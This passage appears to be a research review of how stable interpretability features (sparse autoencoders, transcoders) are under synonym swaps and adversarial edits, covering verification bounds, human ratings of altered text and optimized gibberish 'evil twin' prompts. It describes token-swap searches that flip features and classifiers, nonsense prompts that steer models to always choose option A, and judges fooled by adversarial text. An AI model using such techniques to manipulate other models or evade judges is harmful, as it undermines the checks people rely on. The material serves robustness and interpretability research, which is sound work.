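Researchers use continuous sets like these because there are too many sentences to try. *S-GBT* (2026) applies a typical budget to text classifiers, letting each word stay the same or change to one of its nearest neighbors in embedding space, where each word is a vector. With five alternatives per word, a ten-word sentence has $6^{10}$ versions, about 60 million. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this number is finite but grows exponentially with sentence length, so running the network on every version is impractical.

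The set that Ladner and Althoff define in theory is smaller than a box. For each word, it is the convex hull of the synonyms' embeddings, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) writes any point in such a hull as a weighted mixture,

$$v = \sum_j \beta_j x_j, \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \beta_j = 1$$

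where $x_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th synonym. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, $v$ is a real word. A vector that is half "begin" and half "start" generally isn't.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to resist synonym swaps, using the most damaging mixtures of synonyms' word vectors they could find. They added a penalty that pushed each mixture toward a single word. In one comparison, accuracy under an attack that used real synonyms was 61.6% without the penalty and 78.3% with the largest one, evidently because the training vectors were closer to those of real words.

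### What a certificate covers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every vector in a set. A proof for the whole set also covers every sentence whose vector is in it, so extra vectors don't make the proof wrong. They make it harder to find, because if the property fails for even one mixture, no proof is possible, even if the property holds for every sentence. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the property fails for a sentence.

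A vector in the box on which the features change is a counterexample to a claim about every vector in the box, but it refutes a claim about sentences only if some sentence produces that vector.

The rewordings a certificate covers also depend on how the set was built. If a verifier could start from the hulls of the word embeddings and follow them through the whole model, its certificate would cover every combination of synonyms, even those nobody had run. Current verifiers can't do this for a full language model without the sets becoming too large to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff built a new box at each layer from recorded activations. A rewording they didn't run may produce a vector outside the box, so the certificate is guaranteed to cover only the rewordings they ran, though it may also cover an unknown number of others.

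In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured how many new sentences such boxes contain, using small classifiers, one of which had to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier proved 88.67% of very small boxes around known questions, but these contained only 1.95% of 144,500 automatically reworded questions. Boxes built around word-level edits contained 47.67% of the reworded questions, but the same verifier proved only 1.80% of these boxes, and a stronger one proved 11.69%. A high verification rate can therefore mean that the boxes contain almost no new sentences.

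Casadio and colleagues would have preferred convex hulls to boxes, but the computation needed to find a hull around $p$ points in $m$ dimensions grows as $p^{m/2}$, or $p^{384}$ for GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying the whole model one block at a time, checking that every possible output of one block fits into the box for the next. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

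### Whether the model changed or the explanation is wrong

Even if actual rewordings changed the features as much as the table suggests, the replacement network could still be accurate, because the model itself may compute something different on the reworded sentence. Ladner and Althoff raise this objection themselves. The model changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor edits, which they take as a sign that the model is fragile.

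The prediction is only a rough guide to the computation. A tiny shift can reverse the order of two nearly tied words, and a model can also reach the same word through a different computation. Comparing the features separately for edits that changed the prediction and edits that didn't would be more informative. If the feature overlap were just as low when the prediction stayed the same, a fragile model would be a less convincing explanation.

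Stable features wouldn't prove accuracy either. Ladner and Althoff imagine a replacement network that activates the same harmless features for every input. Its overlap would be 1, but we could learn nothing about the model from it.

One therefore has to check separately whether the replacement network still reproduces what it is meant to. If a synonym changes the model's activations a lot and the autoencoder reconstructs the new activations accurately, the new features reflect a change in the model. If the reconstruction becomes much worse, the autoencoder no longer describes the model well, whether or not its features changed.

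Ladner and Althoff measure this by the largest error in any coordinate. An autoencoder passes at level $\delta$ if

$$\max_i |h_i - \hat{h}_i| \le \delta \quad \text{for every vector } h \text{ in the box}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction of $h$. For a transcoder, the comparison is between its output and the output of the MLP it imitates. They bracket the smallest $\delta$ that works from both sides. A gradient search looks for the largest error it can find, which gives a lower limit. For the upper limit, a verifier passes the whole box through both networks at once and computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible difference between them. If the search finds an error of 3 and the verifier proves that no error exceeds 8, the true worst case lies between 3 and 8.

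For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1, the verified bound was below 1, about as much as the rewordings themselves changed the model's activations. Both the bounds and the errors that the search found grew in later layers, so loose proofs can't be the only reason for the larger bounds. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, whose task is harder.

### Retraining for a smaller error

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that penalizes the size of the whole range of possible errors over a box. This lowered the verified bound by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used an average of 13.9 features per target word, down from 74.4.

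The bound was still large after a 90% reduction. In one set of runs, the median bound after retraining was about 50, while the boxes had a median radius of 0.69. The proof therefore allows an error more than 70 times as large as the variation that the autoencoder is supposed to describe.

The benefit also depends on the size of the box. With boxes of a fixed radius, retraining lowered the median bound from 320 to 95 at a radius of 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 at a radius of 0.01. A box that small contains only vectors very close to the original, so most of the 30 is probably ordinary reconstruction error. The retrained autoencoder seems to reconstruct the original sentence less accurately but make smaller errors on vectors further away.

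The features hardly became more stable. Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee only two or three of the 20 strongest. This number is pessimistic. Suppose a feature's score stays between 4 and 6 across the box. The verifier counts it as safe only if fewer than 20 other features can reach 4 anywhere in the box. If 30 others can, but never more than ten at the same point, the feature always stays in the top 20 and the proof still fails.

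Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability to the model, since the retrained autoencoder follows it more closely. But features can also change when neither the model's activations nor the reconstruction error changes much.

### Features close to the cutoff

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases to study autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. These autoencoders give every feature a score and keep only the $k$ highest. A feature just above the cutoff can drop out because another feature's score passes it, even if its own score has barely changed.

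With $k$ set to 128, common features stayed active on 95.6% of paraphrases and rare ones on 58.5%. On a larger held-out set of 1,712 pairs, rare features stayed active 46.7% of the time. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%. One rare feature ranked 128th on the original sentence but 155th on a paraphrase that preserved the content, so it was no longer active.

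Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 made the reconstruction more accurate but lowered the survival of rare features by 14.8 percentage points on average. An autoencoder can therefore follow the model more closely while its features become less stable, so a tighter error bound doesn't show that the remaining changes come from the model.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so their percentages don't directly apply to features read at a single word. They also point out that some rare features may encode wording. A feature that stands for the word "somebody" should switch off when a paraphrase uses "someone" instead, and this refutes a label only if the label describes the feature by meaning.

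### One token, replaced by anything

Another budget limits the number of edits but allows any replacement. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) let a token-swap search replace one token of a sentence or add one at the end. They tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews and sentences about art and science. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each sentence and read the autoencoder features at the end of this phrase. Because the search changed tokens, every result comes from an actual prompt.

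Editing a single token was usually enough to change most of a sentence's strongest features. For Gemma 2 9B, only about 20% to 30% of the original sentence's strongest features were still among the strongest after the edit, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of roughly 0.11 to 0.18. The search could also nearly double the edited sentence's feature overlap with an unrelated sentence. It could switch more than 60% of individually targeted features on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a feature off.

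Li and colleagues also checked whether the edits affected the model. They trained linear probes on the model's activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful. The edits raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The models' own summaries of the sentences rarely mentioned the inserted token. The researchers conclude that the edits disturbed the autoencoder much more than the model.

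This is good evidence that the broad topic survived, but other parts of a sentence's meaning can still change. One edit turned the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" into "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", replacing part of a company's name with a programming term. The overlap fell to 23.8%. A probe for business news may still work because "profit" remains, but it would be correct for a feature for shops to switch off. Attributing the drop to a fault in the autoencoder would also require showing that it reconstructs the new activations less accurately.

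To see what ordinary edits do, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of each sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. The edited sentences kept 66% to 73% of their strongest features, a Jaccard index of about 0.49 to 0.58. Because these figures come from actual sentences, they are better evidence that a single synonym can change many features than Ladner and Althoff's table is. But the synonyms never switched on or off any of the individual features the researchers had selected, which for the deactivation test were the most active ones.

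The results may differ because the token search could use words that make no sense in the sentence, or because it could try more candidates. When it targeted a single feature, it could try up to 1,000 candidates at each position, compared with 50 synonym versions of the whole sentence. A synonym-only search with as many attempts would show how much of the difference comes from the restriction to synonyms.

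Li and colleagues' experiment also tests whether a feature can fail to fire where it is expected to, which maximizing an activation does not test. One feature of Gemma 2 9B responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". It fired on "hurled" in a sentence about a man who "was stabbed several times" and threw a radio at a post. Changing "several" to "Mesozoic" switched the feature off at "hurled". This refutes the claim that the feature fires on "hurled" in every token sequence. If the claim covers only text people write, "stabbed Mesozoic times" is hardly a fair test, but one could try "many" or "three" instead.

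### Small edits and fluent text

Li and colleagues justify their budget by assuming that the number of edits tracks the change in meaning. If $d(x, x')$ is the smallest number of token edits that turns $x$ into $x'$, and $d_c$ is the distance between their meanings, they assume

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le d_c(x, x') \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The left half rules out perfect synonyms, because every edit has to change the meaning by at least $L_1$. The right half can hold if $L_2$ is large enough, but then a single edit may change the meaning a great deal. Adding "not" to "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is one edit.

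Limiting replacements to neighbors in embedding space doesn't ensure that a sentence keeps its meaning, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings. Automatic paraphrases can also change the meaning. Casadio and colleagues cite a language model that turned a question about whether the user was talking to a human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?"

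A fluency limit would probably reject the "UITableView" headline if the scoring model is good, but it doesn't limit how far a text may move from the original. Tian and colleagues set no such limit on the texts they used to test feature sensitivity, such as new sentences about watermelons. In 79% of comparisons, the new text and one of the feature's original examples didn't share even two consecutive tokens leading up to the word where the feature should fire. If a feature is supposed to respond to a theme, such texts test it better than synonym swaps, which keep most of the sentence and so can't show whether the feature depends on the unchanged parts.

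A search can also satisfy both restrictions and still change what a sentence is about. One of Li and colleagues' edits turned "Federated sales decline in August" into "Federated defenses decline in August". Only one word differs, and the new headline is grammatical. The edit raised the overlap with an unrelated sports headline from 27.1% to 61.3%, but the original and edited headlines mean different things, so the features should change to some extent. Neither counting edits nor measuring perplexity can detect this change in meaning, so one has to ask readers whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

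## Altered sentences judged by people

Researchers used altered sentences to test text classifiers before anyone used them to test features. A word-substitution attack swaps words in a correctly classified text, such as a film review, until the classifier's label changes. The attacks used automatic rules to preserve the meaning, and in two studies, researchers asked people whether the rules worked. The answer depended a good deal on how the researchers asked the question.

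### Four questions about one sentence

One attack changed the review "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give this as an example of a change that makes readers suspicious. Now suppose someone claims that a feature fires on adjectives, and it stays inactive on "Gargantuan". Whether this refutes the claim depends on its scope, and different scopes call for different questions to raters:

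| Question | Likely answer | Claim that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it grammatical? | Yes | The feature fires on adjectives in all grammatical English |
| Could a person have written it? | Perhaps, as a joke | The feature fires on adjectives in all text people write |
| Does it look tampered with? | Yes | The feature fires on adjectives in all reviews that a moderator lets through |
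| Does it mean the same as the original? | No, "great" was praise | The feature fires on praise, however worded |

The claim about grammatical English is false. The claim about moderated reviews still holds, because a moderator would probably have removed this one. The claim about praise also holds, since "gargantuan" only means huge.

Morris and colleagues add that whether a sentence looks suspicious depends on its setting. One that looks normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper, so raters need to know where the text is supposed to come from.

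### Stricter rules and fewer successful attacks

Morris and colleagues had people judge texts altered by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each combination of attack and dataset, they used 100 altered texts and paid ten people per text to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In a separate task with a mixture of real and altered film reviews, raters called 57% of TextFooler's reviews computer-altered, but also 19% of the real ones.

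The researchers then adjusted TextFooler's rules to match what people accept. The attack originally allowed a swap if the two words' vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After asking people which swaps would preserve a sentence's meaning, the researchers raised this minimum to 0.9. They also set a minimum similarity for whole sentences, at the level where raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. Finally, they used a grammar checker to reject any swap that added an error.

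The table shows how often the attack succeeded against BERT, an older language model trained here as a classifier. The last two columns show the results after the researchers removed one of the new rules.

| Dataset | Original rules | Stricter rules | Stricter, no word limit | Stricter, no grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
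| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 11.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 9.0% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 15.4% |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference, and the grammar check made hardly any. A weak search probably doesn't explain the low success rates. On the short reviews, GeneticAttack's search ran the classifier about 160 times as often under the same rules, but the success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

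The claim that at least 80% of reviews keep their classifier label under every permitted swap is clearly false under the original rules, but this test does not refute it under the stricter ones. The same claim about all reviews is false under both sets of rules, because even under the stricter ones, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned the label from negative to positive.

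### Nine attacks and 378 readers

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) describes a larger survey, which covered nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each of 378 adults first read five altered and five unaltered texts of up to 50 words, in mixed order. For each text, they identified the sentiment, rated the grammar and clarity, and judged whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared four other altered texts with their originals.

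Readers judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered. For texts altered by TextFooler, the figure was 61.5%, close to the 57% that Morris and colleagues found. The false alarms on unaltered texts matter for claims about text people write, because a researcher who discarded every prompt that a reader suspected would also discard about a fifth of the human text, along with any counterexamples in it.

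Readers gave the original sentiment for 71.9% of altered texts, compared with 88.8% of unaltered ones. Attacks that preserved the sentiment didn't always look natural. With the IGA attack, readers gave the original sentiment 87.5% of the time but suspected that 59.1% of the texts had been altered. BAE uses a language model to choose words that fit the context, though such words can still reverse a sentence's meaning. Readers suspected only 50.6% of its texts, but their sentiment labels matched the original in just 55.4% of cases, not far above guessing.

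Readers found texts with more altered words more suspicious and less clear. However, the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers assigned a text its original sentiment, so allowing only a few altered words does little to prevent a change of sentiment.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors don't make a text look less natural, but they may have read their figures backwards. The form asked whether the text respects grammar rules, and the paper seems to count "yes" as an error. If "yes" meant that the text was grammatical, readers suspected 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical. Such a mistake would also explain why the paper reports that texts from CLARE, another of the attacks, had the most grammar errors when shown alone but the fewest added errors when shown beside the originals.

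### Rewriting by language models

Texts altered by word substitution have not become much more readable since then. *LBA* (2026) presents a newer word-substitution attack and uses GPT-4o to judge the results. GPT-4o chose the original topic for 87.4% of the altered news texts but rated only 15.5% of the texts as "fully understood". Ten volunteers gave the original sentiment for 70.4% of altered short film reviews and 90.6% of long ones.

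Language models can now rewrite whole sentences. *Q-FAKER* (2025) had four people rate adversarial sentences written by a language model, and reports that the rewriting made the sentences more natural. In *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), 81 people compared pairs of prompts and found those from an automatic search about as fluent as those in a reference set that people had already checked.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared rewrites by people and by a language model. Their classifier labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive. People and Llama 3.3 each had up to ten attempts to reverse the label by rewriting a story without changing its meaning. Another 349 people rated how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. The model's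 rewrites were rated as highly as the original stories, but the human ones were rated lower, so the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human attempts and none of the model's 278. In a 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues on a sentiment classifier, human versions had done better than automatic word swaps.

Llama's rewrites were rated well, but they missed many ways to fool the classifier. When the task was to make a true story look deceptive, people succeeded in 52.2% of the remaining attempts and Llama in 4.2%. When the task was to make a deceptive story look true, Llama succeeded in 90.6% and people in 52.7%. A researcher who relied on Llama's rewrites could have concluded that the classifier nearly always recognizes true stories after rewriting, although people could fool it about half the time. The ratings also test only loosely whether a rewrite keeps the story's meaning,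 because it can change many details that a three-sentence summary leaves out.

Fluent text may also differ from what people write. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) reports that a Mistral-7B language model trained to make machine-written text sound human produced text with a perplexity of 9.0, while the human reference text scored 23.7. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a person could have written a text.

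### Why cross-entropy matched ratings in one study and not in another

Older studies found much weaker correlations between cross-entropy and human fluency ratings than the 0.94 in ContextBench. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) found a correlation of about 0.40 on 2,955 shortened sentences and paragraphs from four automatic systems, each rated by three to five people. The correlation was 0.12 to 0.36 within the output of a single system.

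Kann and colleagues explain that one system's sentences are of similar quality, which lowers the correlation. Suppose ratings depend on cross-entropy in a straight line, plus random noise of constant size. If the correlation is $r$ in a varied set of texts, and one then selects texts whose cross-entropies vary only $k$ times as much, the new correlation $r'$ satisfies

$$\frac{r'}{\sqrt{1-r'^2}} = k\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

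Halving the spread lowers the value from 0.94 to 0.81, and quartering it gives 0.57. The spread would have to shrink to about a sixth of its original size to bring the value down to 0.40.

The ContextBench sample covered a wide range of fluency. Graham and colleagues took 20 sentences each from EPO, its two variants and GPT-4o. In the story task as a whole, 95% of GPT-4o's sentences fell within the fluency window, compared with 40% of EPO's. Including unpenalized search might have widened the sample's range further.

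But range is probably not the whole explanation, because the sentences used by Kann and colleagues also ran from fluent to garbled ("Even $15 was The HSUS"). Their raters agreed much less than ContextBench's five annotators, whose average had a reliability of 0.95. Agreement between Kann and colleagues' individual raters was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With about four raters per sentence, even a perfect fluency score could reach a correlation of only about 0.8 with the ratings. Kann and colleagues also used a much older kind of language model, which may have been worse at scoring unusual sentences.

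They improved the score a little by correcting for rare words. Subtracting each word's overall log-probability raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.45.

For testing a mechanism claim, the correlation among similar texts matters more than the correlation across the whole sample. A string of brackets is easy to reject without a score, but texts near the limit, such as the "(i.e" prompt for the "example" neuron, are harder to judge. The 0.94 correlation is weak evidence of how well cross-entropy ranks those texts. Graham and colleagues could check this by computing the correlation separately for each method, or only for sentences inside the window, though 20 sentences per method would give a rough answer.

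### Disagreement and cost

Raters often disagree even when the question is clear. When Morris and colleagues asked ten people whether an altered sentence had kept its meaning, with five possible answers, on average only about half chose the most common one. The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so they asked about meaning explicitly.

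High agreement doesn't guarantee that raters are measuring the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) analyzes ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. On fluency, one crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were responding to something in common. But their average correlated at only 0.05 with the experts' average. Both groups had the same instructions, although the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second. The reliability of 0.95 in ContextBench likewise doesn't show whether a different kind of reader would give the same ratings.

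Asking people to judge every prompt during a search is also too expensive. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per judgment of meaning. A single EPO run tries about 77,000 prompts, so getting ten judgments of each at that price would cost about $46,000. People can instead judge the few prompts that a search returns, or help set automatic limits beforehand, as in the TextFooler experiment.

### Language models as judges

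A language model can rate far more text than people can. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model rate fluency from 0 to 2 and compared its scores with their own on about 1,200 texts. The scores were identical for 85% of the texts. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.82 between the human raters on a small shared set that also covered other qualities. The researchers still preferred the model's ratings to perplexity, which repetition and sentence length can distort.

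How well a model appears to judge fluency depends on whose ratings it is compared with. In Narayanan's analysis, the largest model's fluency scores correlated at 0.43 with the experts' average and 0.03 with the crowdworkers' average. Larger models matched the experts better than smaller ones did, but they didn't match the crowdworkers any better.

The judge's instructions can also determine the result. *SilentStriker* (2025) tells a GPT judge to be "as generous as possible" and to give even a meaningless sentence 60 to 80 points out of 100 if some of its words are recognizable. By that standard, the nonsensical sentence about shingles in ContextBench would count as fairly natural. A researcher who used this score to select natural counterexamples would be testing a claim about almost any text that contains English words.

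An automated judge that works on ordinary text may fail on the output of a search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of judges of harmful content fell nearly to chance on text from adversarial attacks. Naturalness judges may not fail as badly, but finding out requires people to rate a sample of the prompts the search returned, especially those near the naturalness limit.

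## Gibberish prompts that reproduce a natural prompt's output

Human readers and fluency limits can keep gibberish out of a test, but they may also discard useful evidence. If a model processes gibberish with the same parts it uses for ordinary text, a feature that misfires on gibberish probably misfires on some readable text too. But the misfire is weak evidence about text people write if gibberish triggers computations that ordinary text never does. Some researchers have investigated whether the processing is shared by using pairs of prompts, one readable and one not, that make a model produce nearly the same responses.

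### Matching a prompt by its responses

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions for the chat model Vicuna-7B and searched for an unreadable "evil twin" of each. They sampled 100 responses $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ to the original prompt $p^*$ and estimated how far another prompt $p$ is from it as

$$\hat{d}(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln P(d_i \mid p^*) - \ln P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

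This estimates the KL divergence between the two distributions over responses. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search only has to make the sampled responses as likely as possible, without using the original prompt. A token-swap search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the prompt that produced the responses.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found a prompt with a divergence of 4.4 that, apart from some Cyrillic letters, reads "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect". A typical response to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely after the gibberish and 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. These ratios are for whole responses, so in a response of 100 tokens, a factor of 80 is about 4.5% per token. The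 comparison also favors the search, because it optimized the divergence directly while GPT-4 only guessed.

A fluency penalty made the match worse. On the same 100 instructions, the search without the penalty matched the original more closely 70% of the time. The original prompt is itself readable and has a divergence of zero, so a readable match exists, but the penalized search didn't find it.

Restricting the vocabulary had less effect on the match. Melamed and colleagues kept only the tokens that occur in an English corpus, which removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000, and the match didn't change significantly. The prompts had fewer strange characters but were still mostly unreadable.

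### Words that survive in the gibberish

Many twins keep the important words of the original prompt. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which contains "aerate soil", "ways" and the Hungarian word for "two". This may be why the twins also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the top rating to Gemini Pro's responses for 75 of the 100 twins and GPT-4's responses for 62, but Claude 3 Haiku's responses for only 36.

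Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined the role of each token in gibberish prompts. They collected 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B that each produced exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. About a fifth of the tokens, mostly punctuation, code fragments and function words, could be deleted without changing the continuation. Others could not be deleted but could be replaced with many different words. A third group had only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

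Some replacements changed the continuation much as they would in a normal sentence. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one gibberish prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". This is good evidence that the model was using the word's ordinary meaning in that prompt. The tendency was modest across all replacements that changed a single word of the continuation. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

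The last token mattered most, and it usually fit the beginning of the continuation as well as it would in natural text. In the original Wikipedia prompts, an average of 61% of the tokens could also be removed without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that gibberish prompts work because of how models process language in general.

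These tests compare what happens to the output, though, and two different mechanisms can be equally sensitive to the last token.

### Activations on natural and optimized prompts

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, looked at activations in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that the gibberish prompts would consist of real words. In this model, the gibberish counterpart of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas".

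Removing the final full stop changed the output most for both prompts, with a divergence of 14.8 for the original and 16.2 for the twin. In the base models, which have no chat training, the most influential token was more often punctuation than any other type, and nouns were the most common type at the other ranks. Natural prompts followed a similar pattern.

The optimized prompts used rarer tokens than the natural prompts and used them more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that every token occurs equally often, the optimized prompts scored 0.90 in the story model and 0.93 in Pythia-1.4B, while the natural prompts scored 0.71 and 0.80. The researchers suggest that rare tokens may give the search a stronger signal because models have learned less about them.

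To see whether the activations also differ, they recorded each layer's output at the last token and calculated, for every coordinate $j$,

$$\Delta_j = \bar{h}^{\,\text{natural}}_j - \bar{h}^{\,\text{optimized}}_j$$

where $\bar{h}_j$ is the coordinate's average over all prompts of one kind. They then trained a simple classifier on the few coordinates with the largest differences. It distinguished optimized from natural prompts with high accuracy, while classifiers trained to separate two groups of natural prompts did little better than chance.

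The activations clearly differ, but part of the difference may come from the last token. For example, a request for a web address ended in a full stop after "website", while its gibberish counterpart ended in "?).". A classifier could learn to recognize such endings. Comparing only pairs with the same last token would avoid this problem.

In an ablation test, the researchers checked whether the optimized prompts depend on these coordinates more than natural prompts do. They set the selected coordinates to zero and measured the change in the model's ten most likely next tokens. In most layers, the change was similar for both kinds of prompt, and larger than when they zeroed random coordinates. The first and last layers were exceptions in some models. The researchers had expected a larger change for the optimized prompts.

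This is evidence against a separate gibberish mechanism that works through the selected coordinates, but not strong evidence that the mechanism is shared. The selection favors coordinates with large values. Suppose one coordinate averages 100 on natural prompts and 104 on optimized ones, and another averages 0 and 2. The first ranks higher because its difference is larger, but setting it to zero removes about 100 on both kinds of prompt. Zeroing it is therefore likely to do similar damage to both, even if the rest of the computation differs. A better test would replace the coordinate's value on an optimized prompt with its value on the natural twin, which removes only the difference.

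The researchers also converted each layer's output into next-token probabilities and compared these between the twins. In chat-trained models, the twins started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again near the end. In base models, they already differed more in the early layers. The gibberish seems to reach the same answer by a partly different route, but we don't know how unusual this is without a comparison to pairs of readable prompts with the same meaning, which might also diverge in the middle layers.

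In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) also found that machine-generated and human prompts produce different attention patterns and activate different units, even when the outputs are similar. They tentatively conclude that only natural language recruits a "genuinely linguistic circuit". Their findings are compatible with those from 2025, because a model may use ordinary word meanings for both kinds of prompt but use its machinery for grammar only on ordinary sentences. If so, a misfire of a feature for a topic would be more informative than a misfire of a feature for, say, the subject of a sentence.

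### Questions about scrambled text

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that models recover ordinary structure from scrambled text. They shuffled the words of a natural passage, inserted exclamation marks, and searched from that starting point for a string that two models could translate back into the original. They then gave models the string with a question in plain English. Some passages described invented entities, so the answer had to come from the passage, and others were simple math problems.

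| Passages | Models | Natural | Shuffled with symbols | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | Used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented entities | Others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Math problems | Used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Math problems | Others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled passages contain all the original words, so the search must have added something beyond keywords. Accuracy also rose in models that the search didn't use, so the improvement isn't specific to the two models it did use. But much of the structure disappeared on the math problems, where it matters which number belongs to what.

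Duan and colleagues found that removing a word that appears in the original usually changed the final activations more than removing a noise token did, which supports the idea that models filter out noise. Their evidence for reordering is weaker. The activations for the scrambled and natural versions became more similar as the question was added, but both inputs then ended in the same words, which would make them more similar anyway. When the researchers decoded intermediate activations for "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives" into words, the words came out in nearly the same scrambled order, with some repetition.

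Processing scrambled text also seems to be partly a separate skill from processing natural text. Models trained on scrambled math problems solved 31.8% of new scrambled problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the natural versions. If models only converted scrambled text into natural text before solving the problem, training on the natural versions should have helped about as much.

The strings also retain many words from the original prompts. When the researchers banned these words from the search, the results were much worse. The experiment is therefore more informative about noisy English than about a jumble of brackets and word fragments that happens to activate a neuron.

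### Nonsense instructions

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi et al., 2026) tests whether instructions unrelated to a task can steer a model. A language model wrote instructions about subjects such as sealed rooms and night watches, and a search kept those that led to the desired answers. In one experiment, 65% to 90% of each instruction had to be nonsense, such as random symbols and invented syllables. The table shows results on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, when the aim was to answer correctly or to always choose option A.

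| Model | Correct: readable | Correct: nonsense | Option A: readable | Option A: nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.2% | 29.3% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.9% | 29.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.3% | 35.6% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54.4% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

Batorski and colleagues conclude that structure alone, without coherent text, can change a model's behavior broadly. But every nonsense prompt also contained some plain English, including a rule about how to present the answer. The plain English might account for the whole effect, and testing it without the nonsense would show whether it does. The accuracy scores are also too close to rank the two kinds of prompt. The scores differ by multiples of a fixed step, which suggests a test of about 90 questions, so a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

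For option A, the readable prompts did much better than the nonsense ones, especially with the largest model. The model that wrote the readable prompts had been told to hint at the goal, for instance with "the initial path is the only path". Nonsense can't convey such a hint, which suggests that the target models were responding to the meaning of the readable prompts. The experiment didn't examine activations, and the researchers leave the internal mechanism open.

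### How small overlaps add up

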